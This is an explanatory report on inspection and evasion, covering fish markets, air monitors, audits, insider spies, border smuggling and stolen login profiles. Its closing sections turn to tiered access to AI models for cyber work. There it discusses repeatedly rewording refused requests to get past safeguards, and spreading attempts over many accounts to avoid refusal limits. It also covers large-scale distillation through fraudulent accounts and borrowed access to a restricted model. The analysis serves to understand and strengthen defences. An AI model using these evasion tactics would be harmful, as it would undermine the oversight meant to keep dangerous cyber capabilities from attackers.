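Groups that inspectors visited once a week reduced their hake sales by 16 points, while groups visited twice a week reduced theirs by only 7. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak argue that sellers learn from each inspection. A seller who notices that inspectors rarely open the coolers at the back can keep the hake there, and more frequent visits let sellers notice this sooner.

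The difference between one and two visits could well be chance, so it is weak evidence for inspecting less often. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, frequent visits do worse only until everyone has learned the tricks. After that, a higher chance of a visit deters more people. But the result is still a good reason to look for loopholes before paying for more inspections. For example, an airport that doubled its staff searches while a scanner was broken would give twice as many workers the chance to notice the fault.

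The trial also tested an information campaign, in which the fisheries service sent letters to households and put up posters asking people not to buy hake in September. The campaign reduced sales by 13 points, and sellers who faced only the campaign did not hide or freeze any fish, since they had no inspections to evade. The government later expanded the campaign.

### Clean air one day in six

American local governments could look up when the federal government would measure their air. Many of the Environmental Protection Agency's monitoring sites sampled airborne particles only one day in six, following a calendar the agency published a year ahead. A site on this schedule cost about $21,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for one that sampled every day.

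Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a NASA satellite that passed over every morning to compare the air on the one day in six when monitors ran with the air on the five days when they didn't. Near 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties, between 2001 and 2013, the air held 1.6 percent more particles on unmonitored days. Weekday traffic can't explain the difference, because the six-day schedule rotates through every day of the week.

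Zou also checked places where nobody had a reason to cheat, and found no gap around sites that sampled every day or around monitors for pollutants that had no legal limit. When a site on the six-day schedule closed, the gap there disappeared, even though the EPA's calendar continued.

A gap of 1.6 percent is small, but it averages over places and times with very different incentives. The gap was close to zero after a month of good air, but above 7 percent after a month in which fine-particle pollution had exceeded the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. If pollution is 7 percent higher on the five unmonitored days out of six, the true average is almost 6 percent higher than the monitor records. A county with a true level of 15.5 would record about 14.6 and appear to comply. This estimate is rough because the satellite measures the whole column of air and the legal test uses a three-year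 average.

Local governments probably caused some of the gap. In 346 cities and other areas, they were 10 percent more likely to begin a public pollution warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on a monitored day. That accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou examined, so the warnings can't explain the whole gap. Places with many wood-product factories, which often run below capacity, also had larger gaps, perhaps because such factories can easily cut production for a day.

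Evidence from closed sites suggests that polluters cut back on monitored days without polluting more on the others. The schedule may therefore have made the air slightly cleaner one day in six, while causing the readings to understate pollution on the other five.

Sites that sampled one day in three had a gap of less than 0.3 percent, which could be chance. More frequent checks seem to have helped here, though they may have backfired in Chile. Air monitoring has no equivalent of the unchecked cooler at the back, so each extra day of sampling leaves less time to pollute unobserved. Even so, Zou found signs of gaming at some of these sites, where there was no daily monitor nearby.

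#### Running your own monitor

Unpredictable inspection dates would not be enough if the people being inspected could turn off the equipment. Local governments run many of the air pollution monitors in the United States. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021; journal version 2026) tested whether monitors tended to stop working when the local government had forecast bad air and issued a warning. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with this suspicious pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

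China uses outside firms to run its air-monitoring stations, but a city can still do business with the firm that monitors it. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, finds a clear drop in air pollution around the time that cities sign contracts with their monitoring firms. The title suggests that the air may not really have improved. An airport would have a similar conflict of interest if the contractor that employed its cleaners also screened them.

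### Audits that people cannot avoid

Everyone in these studies could move their rule-breaking to a road, market or day that wasn't checked. Announced checks have worked better where people could not do this.

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. The government normally audited about 4 percent of such projects. In randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads, estimated what the materials and work should have cost, and compared that estimate with what the village claimed to have spent. The promise of an audit reduced the share of money that went missing by eight percentage points.

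These officials already knew the pattern, since the chance of an audit was 100 percent, and they couldn't avoid it by moving the road or building it on another day. But they found another way to benefit, through hiring. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of the people running the project were more likely to get jobs on it. Auditors can find missing gravel by comparing receipts with materials more easily than they can object to the hiring of a relative who did the work.

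The total damage may have fallen anyway, because a village that hires the headman's nephew still gets its road. In airport security, the equivalent would be smugglers switching from guns to something the search doesn't look for, and whether that is progress depends on what they switch to.

In 2003, Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending auditors to examine how they had spent federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities that had already been audited with others that had not, and found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent. The lottery is public, but a mayor can't change how money was spent before his town was selected. He can try to alter the records, though this is harder if they must account for a school that was never built.

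By the time an official learns that auditors have chosen his project or town, it is too late to avoid the audit. A fixed location alone doesn't prevent evasion, as air monitoring in the United States shows. A city can't move away from its monitor, but the monitor runs only one day in six, so the city can allow more pollution on the other days. An audit of a whole road or a whole year's accounts leaves no such gap, so announcing it can deter people without showing them how to avoid it.

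### From drivers and fish sellers to insiders

Insiders would probably learn faster than the people in these studies. A Chilean fish seller typically needed about four inspections to adopt a trick, which took two to four weeks. At an 8 percent selection rate, an airport worker who enters five times a week would need about ten weeks to experience four searches, but ten workers who compare notes would need only one week.

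A determined insider will also go to more trouble than the drunk drivers of Rajasthan, who wanted to get home and faced a modest penalty. Munoz, the Orlando gun smuggler, hid in a bathroom for hours to earn a few thousand dollars, so waiting for a search team to leave would hardly have put him off. But he risked prison, and a much smaller chance of being caught may deter people when the punishment is so severe. None of these studies can show which effect is stronger.

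We can learn very little about rare offenders from the averages in field trials. Suppose 1,000 workers sometimes carry forbidden items through staff doors, and ten of them are gun smugglers, the people the checks are meant to catch. A new inspection schedule halves the rule-breaking among the other 990 and has no effect on the ten. Total rule-breaking falls by 49.5 percent, whereas it would have fallen by 50 percent if the smugglers had responded like everyone else. No realistic trial could detect that difference.

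For this reason, the findings on evasion probably apply to insiders better than the findings on deterrence do. A smuggler can presumably find an unchecked door, since ordinary drivers can find unchecked roads. Rotation prevented a third of night accidents, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a third of smugglers.

The researchers could detect the evasion only because they had a second source of information, from accident records, mystery shoppers and a satellite, that the people under inspection didn't control. An airport could get similar information from covert testers if they spent time among the staff, heard the same warnings, and were free to turn back and try another entrance.

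## How do trusted people and trusted accounts become the weak point?

Organisations vet people partly so that they can check them less afterwards. But someone who passes the vetting honestly may turn against the organisation years later, or take a bribe from outsiders who need an accomplice. Criminals can also use a trusted person's car or login without that person knowing. Insiders who have turned against the organisation may be able to read the files of the investigators looking for them.

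*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) reports that most known insiders who betrayed an organisation began to do so after joining it, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. This pattern can appear even when vetting of new recruits works well. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and ten of them intend harm. Vetting rejects eight of the ten, along with 50 honest applicants, so the employer hires two people who intend harm and 940 honest ones. If one in 100 of the honest recruits turns later, that adds about nine offenders. More than 80 percent of the offenders then turned after joining, even though vetting cut the total from about 20 to 11. A better entry check would not have stopped those nine, because they became a threat only after they were hired.

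### Turning after the background check

In 1985 Aldrich Ames, an experienced CIA officer with access to the agency's Soviet cases, was going through a divorce. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 1994 report, he had agreed to take on $33,350 in credit-card and other debts and to pay his wife another $12,600. In April he left a letter at the Soviet embassy in Washington, offering information he considered almost worthless and asking for $50,000. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, paid him in May. In June he gave it documents identifying more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources.

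Ames's trusted position made this easy. His supervisor and the FBI had approved his contacts with Soviet officials, whom he was supposed to be assessing as possible sources, so his visits did not look suspicious. He carried the documents out of headquarters in plastic bags, knowing that the CIA no longer examined packages that employees took out of the building, a base check it had dropped for people it trusted.

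In May 1986 Ames took a routine polygraph test, his first in ten years. The polygraph, which records bodily reactions to questions, showed a reaction when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had tried to recruit him. Ames said that his job involved trying to recruit people, and that he worried the Soviets would approach him at his next posting, in Rome. The examiner repeated the questions, judged him truthful and described him as "bright [and] direct". Ames passed again in 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Spy Suspect Eluded CIA Safeguards*.

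FBI examiners who studied Ames's 1986 polygraph charts in June 1993 thought the CIA had never resolved the warning, and they saw further signs of deception in his answers about disclosing secrets. Investigators already had strong evidence against him by then, which may have influenced how the FBI read the charts. But the original examiner had noticed a warning too, and Ames persuaded him to dismiss it. An insider's job can give them innocent explanations that an outsider wouldn't have.

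After his arrest, Ames said that he might not have started spying if he had known he would face a polygraph the next year. That was easy to say by then, but if it is true, the CIA lost some deterrence by not telling him. In the Indonesian road audits, officials stole less when they knew in advance that an audit was certain.

Dismissing someone over what a security check finds can backfire, because he keeps what he has learned. The CIA hired Edward Lee Howard in 1981 and gave him details of its Moscow operations as part of his training. It abruptly dismissed him in 1983 after he made damaging admissions during a polygraph test. He grew bitter and revealed the operations to the KGB.

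### Bribing someone inside

Two US border officers near San Diego, Jesse Clark Garcia and Diego Bonillo, helped drug traffickers get past inspection. The officers told the traffickers when they would be on duty and in which lanes, according to *Two CBP Officers Plead Guilty to Allowing Drugs to Enter the U.S* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California. The traffickers then sent their cars through those lanes. Prosecutors say Garcia earned at least $10,000 per vehicle, according to FreightWaves' *Ex-CBP officer used emoji code*.

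One bribed officer could provide safe crossings for years. Bonillo admitted letting in at least 75 kilograms of fentanyl and received a 15-year prison sentence. Garcia, who had been sharing his schedule since at least 2021, received a nine-year sentence in August 2026.

If supervisors randomly reassigned officers to lanes every half hour, a corrupt officer could still send a message on arriving at a booth, but a car already in the queue might reach a different officer. This would make the bribe less valuable even if supervisors didn't know who was corrupt.

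An outside group can also use one recruit to find others. In 1989 the KGB asked Ames for leads on people in the CIA it might recruit. A colleague is well placed to know who is short of money or angry about a missed promotion.

### Reading the investigators' files

Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow, with long breaks, during most of his 25 years as an FBI agent. From 1995 he worked at the State Department, where the FBI gave him a computer connected to its Automated Case Support system. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), he repeatedly searched the system for his own name and address, and for the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. When nothing came up, he could assume the FBI did not suspect him.

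Each search was a probe that gave Hanssen far more information than any probe in the Carnival Booth model, because he could sit at his desk and look up what an airline passenger has to guess.

In spring 1999 Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who had broken off contact with Moscow in 1991, found documents in the FBI's computer system about its search for a damaging Russian spy. Hanssen was the spy, but investigators suspected a CIA officer, whose name he learned within a day. The FBI had not intended to put these documents in the system, but staff had uploaded many of them by mistake. The inspector general concluded that Hanssen went back to spying that year for two reasons, this discovery and money.

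The system could record who searched for what, but the FBI reviewed those records only after an allegation of wrongdoing. No one had accused Hanssen, so the FBI didn't review his searches, which would have justified an allegation. An employee might search for his own name out of curiosity, but Hanssen would have found it much harder to explain why he kept searching for his address together with obscure outdoor spots where Russian officers left packages.

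Checking who has opened a case file works better if someone outside the investigation does it. At the time of the inspector general's 2003 report, the FBI relied on the agents in charge of each case to do this, and they received no immediate notice of unauthorised attempts. An agent may be too busy to check for weeks, and can ignore his own searches if he is corrupt.

Border investigations can leak in the same way. 10News reports that Bonillo once told the traffickers that law enforcement officers were following one of their drivers. Prosecutors say this allowed the driver to abandon the vehicle at a shopping centre and escape.

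Restricting access to files can also hinder investigations. After the attacks of September 2001, senior FBI officials lifted many restrictions on the case system because they were apparently slowing the investigation, according to Route Fifty's *FBI study* (2002). This was only months after Hanssen's arrest, and the officials essentially didn't consult the FBI's security staff. Agents who can't see each other's files may miss connections between cases. Recording and reviewing searches interferes less with their work than locking the files, but it catches misuse only after someone has read the files.

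### Using an honest member's car

If smugglers can hide drugs on the cars of people in a trusted tier, they don't have to corrupt those people. SENTRI is a US programme that lets vetted travellers entering from Mexico use faster lanes with lighter inspection. At San Ysidro, south of San Diego, members could wait less than 15 minutes at rush hour while other drivers waited more than two hours. Members made 12.6 million vehicle crossings in 2013, more than twice as many as four years earlier.

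KPBS's *Smugglers Use SENTRI Drivers To Move Drugs Across San Diego Border* describes how smugglers attached drugs to the undersides of cars in Mexico and collected them after the owners crossed. The smugglers favoured drivers with regular habits. In one case, police removed more than 13 pounds of heroin from a car after a motorist saw the containers and feared a bomb.

US officials had counted 29 cases of drivers unknowingly carrying drugs under their cars in the San Diego area since July 2011. Six of the drivers had got past the inspectors. The count leaves out loads that smugglers recovered as planned, because the cars' owners never noticed them, so these figures don't show that inspectors stopped about 80 percent of such loads.

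A smuggling case in El Paso suggests how large the uncounted share can be. Jesus Chavez targeted people who used the dedicated commuter lane there, and pleaded guilty to conspiring to import more than 1,000 kilograms of marijuana, according to KVIA's *Man convicted in drug smuggling operation involving unsuspecting border commuters sentenced*. The bags that police found in commuters' cars held about 50 pounds each, so 1,000 kilograms would fill about 44 of them. But KUT's *El Paso Teacher Becomes Unwitting Drug Smuggler* mentions only five drivers found with drugs, including the teacher. The comparison is rough, because Chavez may have moved some of the marijuana in other ways.

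The teacher spent more than a month in a Mexican jail before an FBI complaint against the smugglers cleared her. A doctor also went to jail, according to the ABA Journal's *Man Convicted in Mexico-US Pot Smuggling Scheme That Ensnared Innocent Drivers*. Chavez received a 20-year sentence and had to pay his victims $140,000.

SENTRI's background checks may have worked perfectly in these cases, because the drivers were honest. But the checks covered only the drivers, while the lighter inspection also applied to their cars, which stood unattended for hours. In the two-tier model, an attacker then needs almost no effort to enter the trusted tier, and vetting members more strictly does not make entry harder.

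Smugglers could also spot members' cars, which inspectors checked less, by their windshield stickers. The border agency had issued these to members for years. Vehicles no longer needed them, and the agency had stopped issuing them by 2013, but many drivers left them on.

The problem is harder to investigate because a guilty courier can claim to be an honest member. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) describes a woman who said someone must have planted drugs in her car and showed investigators messages from a supposed employer. Her accomplice later admitted that he had helped her smuggle drugs seven times and had written fake messages before each trip in case she got caught.

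An inspection of the car catches the drugs whether or not the driver knows about them. In 2009 a detector dog alerted to an SUV waiting in the SENTRI lane at San Ysidro, and officers found more than 76 pounds of marijuana in its roof, according to CBP's *'Trusted Traveler' Arrested for Alleged Narcotic Smuggling* (2009). A dog can check a line of waiting cars without slowing it much, so a trusted lane can keep this part of the base check.

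### Stolen device profiles

Many websites use risk-based access control and ask for a second proof of identity only when a login comes from an unfamiliar device. This gives thieves a reason to steal whatever makes a device look familiar.

In *Impersonation-as-a-Service* (2020), Michele Campobasso and Luca Allodi studied an invitation-only Russian marketplace that offered profiles of more than 260,000 internet users. A profile could include passwords, the cookies websites use to remember a visitor, and technical details of the user's device. With these, a buyer could appear to be the real user on their own device and avoid the extra security check that a password alone would often have triggered.

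In April 2023 police in several countries took action against Genesis Market, a large marketplace of this kind. The US Justice Department said the market had offered data from more than 1.5 million infected computers since 2018, including over 80 million sets of login details. That is an average of about 50 per computer, so one careless download could expose the logins for a person's bank, employer and email at once.

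As with the cars at San Ysidro, vetting the account holder more thoroughly doesn't help, because the account holder is honest. A website can make the stolen profile less useful by letting trust in a device expire quickly, or by asking for fresh proof of identity before serious actions such as large payments. Each extra request removes some of the convenience of using a familiar device.

### Why colleagues miss the signs

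In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), the nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan draw on past failures to warn managers against assuming that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations, that background checks will solve them, or that staff will recognise and report warning signs. All three mistakes occurred in the Ames and Hanssen cases.

After losing many of its Soviet sources in the 1980s, the FBI kept looking for the spy at the CIA. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, the FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees in this search until it identified Hanssen in late 2000. It investigated an innocent CIA officer for years, despite having information that the spy might work for the FBI.

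Hanssen had only one background reinvestigation, in 1996, 17 years after he started spying. The investigators mainly interviewed references he had named. They did not interview Hanssen himself and had no access to his personnel file or credit reports. They still found several warning signs, but nobody followed up on them.

Ames's colleagues in Rome saw many warning signs. Some knew that he was often too drunk to work after lunch, and one knew that he and his wife ran up telephone bills of $5,000 a month. A subordinate searched the office records and found that he wasn't reporting all his meetings with a Soviet official, but told no senior manager. The local security officer raised the drinking and spending with the senior CIA officer in Rome. But Ames had told people that his wife's family was rich, and nobody put the concerns in his personnel or security file. The CIA had looked into his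 wife's background before the marriage and heard the same story about her family from friends, but it made no financial checks in Colombia to confirm the story.

Each of these signs had an innocent explanation, but they would have been more worrying together in one file. Suppose one officer in 10,000 is a spy, and three warning signs are each five times as common among spies as among other officers. One sign raises the chance that an officer is a spy to about 1 in 2,000. If the signs are independent, all three together raise it to about 1 in 80. That would justify checking the officer's bank account, though it is far from proof. The real chance would be lower because the signs overlap; people who drink heavily, for example, may also spend heavily.

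Someone also has to be responsible for receiving the reports. In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. The supervisor dismissed the concern, partly because no rule required him to pass it on. Years later, FBI technicians caught Hanssen trying to install password-breaking software and reported him to the security manager. Hanssen said he had needed the software to connect a colour printer, and nobody recorded the incident in his file.

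Bunn and Sagan chose their cases because something had gone wrong. Other organisations probably have the same bad habits but no spies, so the cases can't show how much each habit adds to the danger. Martin and Mercer, who are sympathetic to personnel security, admit that the evidence for many of its practices is limited. Organisations can still follow the lesson about reporting by keeping a central file, which costs little compared with a polygraph programme.

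### Vetting people continuously

Hanssen told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of being caught was very high. He named financial disclosure as the measure most likely to have deterred him. The FBI never asked him to complete a detailed disclosure form, and he put KGB cash into a savings account in his own name at a bank a block from headquarters. His claim, like Ames's remark about the polygraph, may be an attempt to shift the blame to his employer. But he knew about the new search for spies that the FBI and CIA began in 1991, and he stopped spying just as it started, so he seems to have paid some attention to the risk.

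Vetting can also make later investigations easier by keeping the trusted group small. By 1993 the CIA and FBI had a list of 40 CIA employees with access to the operations that the KGB had uncovered, and Ames was on it. In 1987 the FBI tried to list everyone who had known about two of its own lost sources, but it could not, because it had let too many people see the files and kept poor records of who saw them.

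*Continuous vetting* is meant to catch people who change after joining. An employer runs automated checks of records such as arrests and debts and follows up when something new appears, instead of reinvestigating everyone every few years. With reviews every five years, a person who gets into trouble at a random time goes two and a half years on average before the next one. A monthly check cuts the average delay to about two weeks, if the trouble leaves a record.

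Ames's debts might have produced an alert in early 1985, before he approached the Soviets. A few months later the KGB's money had resolved them, so an automated debt check would have shown that his finances had improved. Financial disclosure also covers unexplained wealth, but Ames had prepared an explanation for his.

Most people with debts or a difficult divorce never betray anyone. Suppose a million people hold clearances and 100 of them are spies. If continuous vetting flags 80 percent of the spies and 2 percent of everyone else, it produces about 20,000 alerts, and only 80 of them, or one in 250, concern spies. An employer that suspended everyone on the list would harm thousands of honest staff and might lead a few to turn to spying, as Howard did. The first response to an alert should therefore be cheap and mild, such as a conversation, an offer of help with the debt or a look at recent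 computer searches. After Ames's arrest, the FBI's senior managers rejected random polygraph tests largely because they feared false accusations. That worry was reasonable, but they could still have audited searches or asked about money.

The US government began moving its cleared workforce to continuous vetting in 2018, under a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0. The Defense Department planned to finish the computer system meant to support it in 2019 but was still building it in 2025, and GAO has criticised the repeated delays.

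### Requiring two people

Under the *two-person rule*, nobody can carry out a sensitive action alone. Militaries use it for nuclear weapons, and a company might use it for large payments. If one employee in 100 is corrupt and the employer picks pairs at random, only about one pair in 10,000 has two corrupt members.

This figure is misleading if corrupt employees can wait. Suppose two officers in a unit of 100 are working together, and a supervisor draws new pairs at random for every shift. The chance that the two are paired on any given shift is 1 in 99. But they may need only one shift together, and the chance of getting at least one over 250 shifts is 92 percent.

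If pairs were permanent, the two conspiring officers would have only a 1 in 99 chance of ever working together. But permanent partners get to know each other well, so one can more easily recruit the other or stop watching him. An employer could instead draw the second person from a different unit at the last moment. The conspirators would then also have to recruit people in that unit, and would risk approaching someone who reports them.

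Bunn and Sagan warn against assuming that insiders won't conspire. Two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her together in 1984. The Orlando gun smugglers also worked as a pair, and the traffickers near San Diego had an officer at each of two border crossings. An outside organiser can choose accomplices to fit the rule, so the calculation for random pairs does not apply.

The rule can also fail without collusion if the second person simply agrees with the first. When the CIA's polygraph examiner decided in 1986 that Ames was telling the truth, the examiner's supervisors reviewed the result and agreed. A second reviewer adds more if he reaches his own conclusion before hearing the first reviewer's.

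A second person also doesn't help much when the secret is something people can remember. In August and September 1985, Ames was one of three CIA officers who questioned Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB colonel who had defected to the United States. Ames told the KGB everything Yurchenko was saying. He was sometimes alone with Yurchenko, but a colleague in the room would have done little to prevent the leak.

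## Does tiered access to AI models fail in the same ways?

AI companies sort their users into tiers because the same request can come from someone repairing software or from someone attacking it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer needs the answer to fix the flaws, but someone who stole the code could use it to break in. Because the wording doesn't show which of them is asking, OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, now also look at who the user is.

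### The tiers in late 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which let people who had proved their identity do security work with fewer refusals. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only a few dozen organisations, through a scheme called Project Glasswing, because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for general release. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's approach to the same risk of making its tools more widely available to people it had verified.

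In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos. It blocked some high-risk questions about cybersecurity and biology and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. In August, OpenAI divided its programme, now called Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes a public version that helps with defensive tasks such as secure code review but won't create exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw).

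On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers to replace Glasswing and an earlier single-level verification programme.

| Users | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which block most cyber work | GPT-6 Astra, which blocks advanced tasks such as creating exploits |
| Verified defenders | Defense Access, for individuals and organisations | Daybreak Blue |
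| Offensive testers | Red Team Access, for up to 75 people per organisation | Daybreak Red, where a limited number of customers can use GPT-6 Cyber |
| Testers of critical systems such as power grids | Specialized Access, for up to 25 people per organisation | – |

Both companies have kept widening access since then. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber to some Daybreak Red customers in November. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that verified cybersecurity teams in the US public sector could use a newer model, Mythos 5.2, on Amazon's government cloud service.

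In April, members of Anthropic's trusted tier got access to a better model. Now all three verified tiers include the Mythos models, and they differ mainly in what the safeguards block. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, approval relaxes only the cyber safeguards, so a verified security team faces the same limits on biology questions as everyone else.

The difference between the tiers is large. ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad* describes an internal Anthropic test in which Opus 5.5 worked through 50 offensive scenarios. Under Defense Access, the safeguards blocked 46 of the attempts at some point. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. A block "at some point" may come after the model has done part of the work, and the test had no independent audit. Even so, an attacker who got into the Red Team tier would clearly gain a lot. In the two-tier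 model from earlier, a gap this wide is safe only if the upper tier is very hard for attackers to enter.

### What users can see

Users of AI models know their access tier because they applied for it and received a decision by email, whereas airline passengers under CAPS had to infer theirs from how staff treated them. Users can also see when the model refuses a request, and they can detect rerouting if they can tell which model answered.

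A refusal is weak evidence of how the company regards the user, though. Anthropic warns that even approved users may be blocked from work their tier allows. OpenAI tells approved customers what to check if they still see a cyber safety message, starting with whether they are in the right workspace.

Users can't see which rule triggered a block, whether software has flagged their conversation for human review, or whether the company has linked their account to others. These checks are hidden, like the scanning of checked luggage under CAPS. They don't stop the model from giving a harmful answer, but they may later reveal who received it.

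Anthropic's tiers therefore work differently from an airport's trusted lane. A PreCheck member gets a lighter search and leaves hardly any record of what was in her bag. A verified Claude user is blocked less often, but he has proved who he is and, by default, lets Anthropic retain his data to look for misuse.

AI companies' records of how customers use their models have gaps. Organisations with an exemption from data retention can use Anthropic's programme internally without having their data retained. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warned of limits on access for customers who reach its models through another company's platform, where OpenAI may see less of who the user is and what they want. If a company has no records to inspect, relaxing the blocks amounts to lighter screening.

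### How quickly can someone test the blocks?

If a user keeps rewording a forbidden request, and each wording has an independent 1 percent chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63 percent. A smuggler with the same chance per attempt would have to try to carry a gun past airport officers 100 times to reach those odds, and would risk arrest each time. The user can make 100 attempts in an afternoon and loses nothing when one fails, unless the company keeps count of failed attempts.

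If the company suspends any account after ten refusals, the user's chance of success falls to just under 10 percent. But someone with 20 accounts gets 200 attempts and an 87 percent chance. The limit works only if accounts are hard to get or the company can tell that they belong to one person. These figures probably overstate the danger, because safeguards that detect the subject of a request tend to block every version of it.

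A strict limit would also suspend many honest people. Public models block most cyber work, so an ordinary security analyst might reach ten refusals in a morning. Verification helps here in a way that has no clear parallel at airports. If 1,000 public users keep hitting the cyber safeguards and ten of them are attackers, only 1 percent of the accounts with many refusals are worth investigating. If 900 of the honest users get verified and stop hitting the blocks, attackers make up 10 percent of the remaining accounts. The trusted tier therefore makes refusals in the ordinary tier a better warning sign, provided that the attackers don't get verified too.

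### Spreading the work over many accounts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to copy its abilities. This technique, called *distillation*, trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Companies often distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms prohibited this use, and Anthropic did not offer Claude in China. Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations. The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused.

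These accounts needed no trusted status because their operators wanted ordinary answers, in huge numbers. The 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each. A busy programmer could make that many in a few weeks, so a cap on each account would probably not have exposed the network. But usage varied a lot around that average. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* attributes 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

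Anthropic traced the accounts to the three companies using internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data. In response, it has been developing software to recognise this kind of traffic, sharing information with other AI companies and tightening account verification.

If a company can link fraudulent accounts to each other, adding accounts to a network can put the existing ones at greater risk. Suppose the company has a 1 percent chance each month of catching each fraudulent account, independently of the others. A network of 24,000 accounts would lose about 240 a month, which its owner could easily replace. Now suppose the accounts fall into groups of 100 that share a payment method, and catching one exposes the whole group. The chance of catching at least one account in a group is 63 percent, so the network would lose about 15,000 accounts in the first month.

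Martonosi and Barnett objected to the Carnival Booth model on the grounds that screeners may be able to connect a group's members. This objection is stronger for AI companies, which have much better data than airports for making such connections because they process every payment and request.

Banning the accounts stops further copying but can't retrieve the 16 million answers. Anthropic says MiniMax's network moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. If an investigation had taken a month, the network would have collected four weeks of answers from the new model.

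For some cyber misuse, the company can limit the damage afterwards. If its records show that a banned user learned of a flaw in a program, it can tell the program's owner, and the answer will be of little use once everyone has installed a patch. No similar fix exists for a dangerous answer about biology, or for answers already used to train another model.

### Borrowing someone else's access

A handful of people in a private online forum began using Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg first reported this on 21 April, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The Next Web reported that the forum's members collected information about unreleased AI models and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. They got access partly through a member who worked for one of Anthropic's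 contractors. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the contractor's work as evaluation.

Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems, and that it had seen no sign of the activity spreading beyond them. Its wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that it learned of the intrusion from journalists. The model had been available for at least a week by then, and the group had been using it regularly. If Anthropic had not noticed the intrusion, keeping records of requests was not enough, because someone also has to recognise when the wrong person is using an approved login.

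The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cybersecurity, so the known harm was small. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that "it was bound to happen" because thousands of people probably had access across the roughly 40 chosen companies. He also said that China must already have the model, but this is a guess. The incident shows weak control at one supplier, which makes a second breach more plausible but isn't evidence that one happened.

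A simple calculation supports Lindner's point about numbers. If 2,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one leak is 86 percent. At the same rate, an organisation that keeps to Anthropic's current limit of 25 people for Specialized Access has only about a 2.5 percent chance. But 200 such organisations would have 5,000 users between them, and the chance of a leak somewhere would be over 99 percent. The limit makes a leak easier to trace and gives each organisation a small group to supervise, but it can't make a large programme leakproof.

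Vetting the 40 companies more strictly wouldn't have prevented the April incident, because the access came through a contractor. The smugglers who used SENTRI members' cars also relied on something the vetting didn't cover, and so do the buyers of stolen device profiles.

Anthropic's current rules for customers address several ways of borrowing someone else's access. Only people on the team named in the application may have Red Team or Specialized Access, and they must use accounts and devices that their organisation controls. If an organisation exceeds its limit on the Claude Console, Anthropic's service for developers, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. Defense Access accepts only access keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December it will not accept access keys at all. A seven-day key stolen at a random moment would work for another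 three and a half days on average. Expiry doesn't prevent an employee from signing in to their own account and letting someone else use it.

Anthropic mostly relies on organisations' own statements that they have these security measures in place. It asks applicants for the Red Team tier for evidence it can check, such as an entry in a public register or a client reference. But a register can confirm that a firm exists and employs qualified testers without showing whether the firm controls its laptops.

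An approved customer could also give others access by building the model into a product. OpenAI bans resale and any use of Trusted Access for outside customers. Anthropic allows some services with separate approval, provided their customers never write requests to the model or see its raw output. Under Anthropic's rule, a small company can benefit from the model through a security firm without getting access itself.

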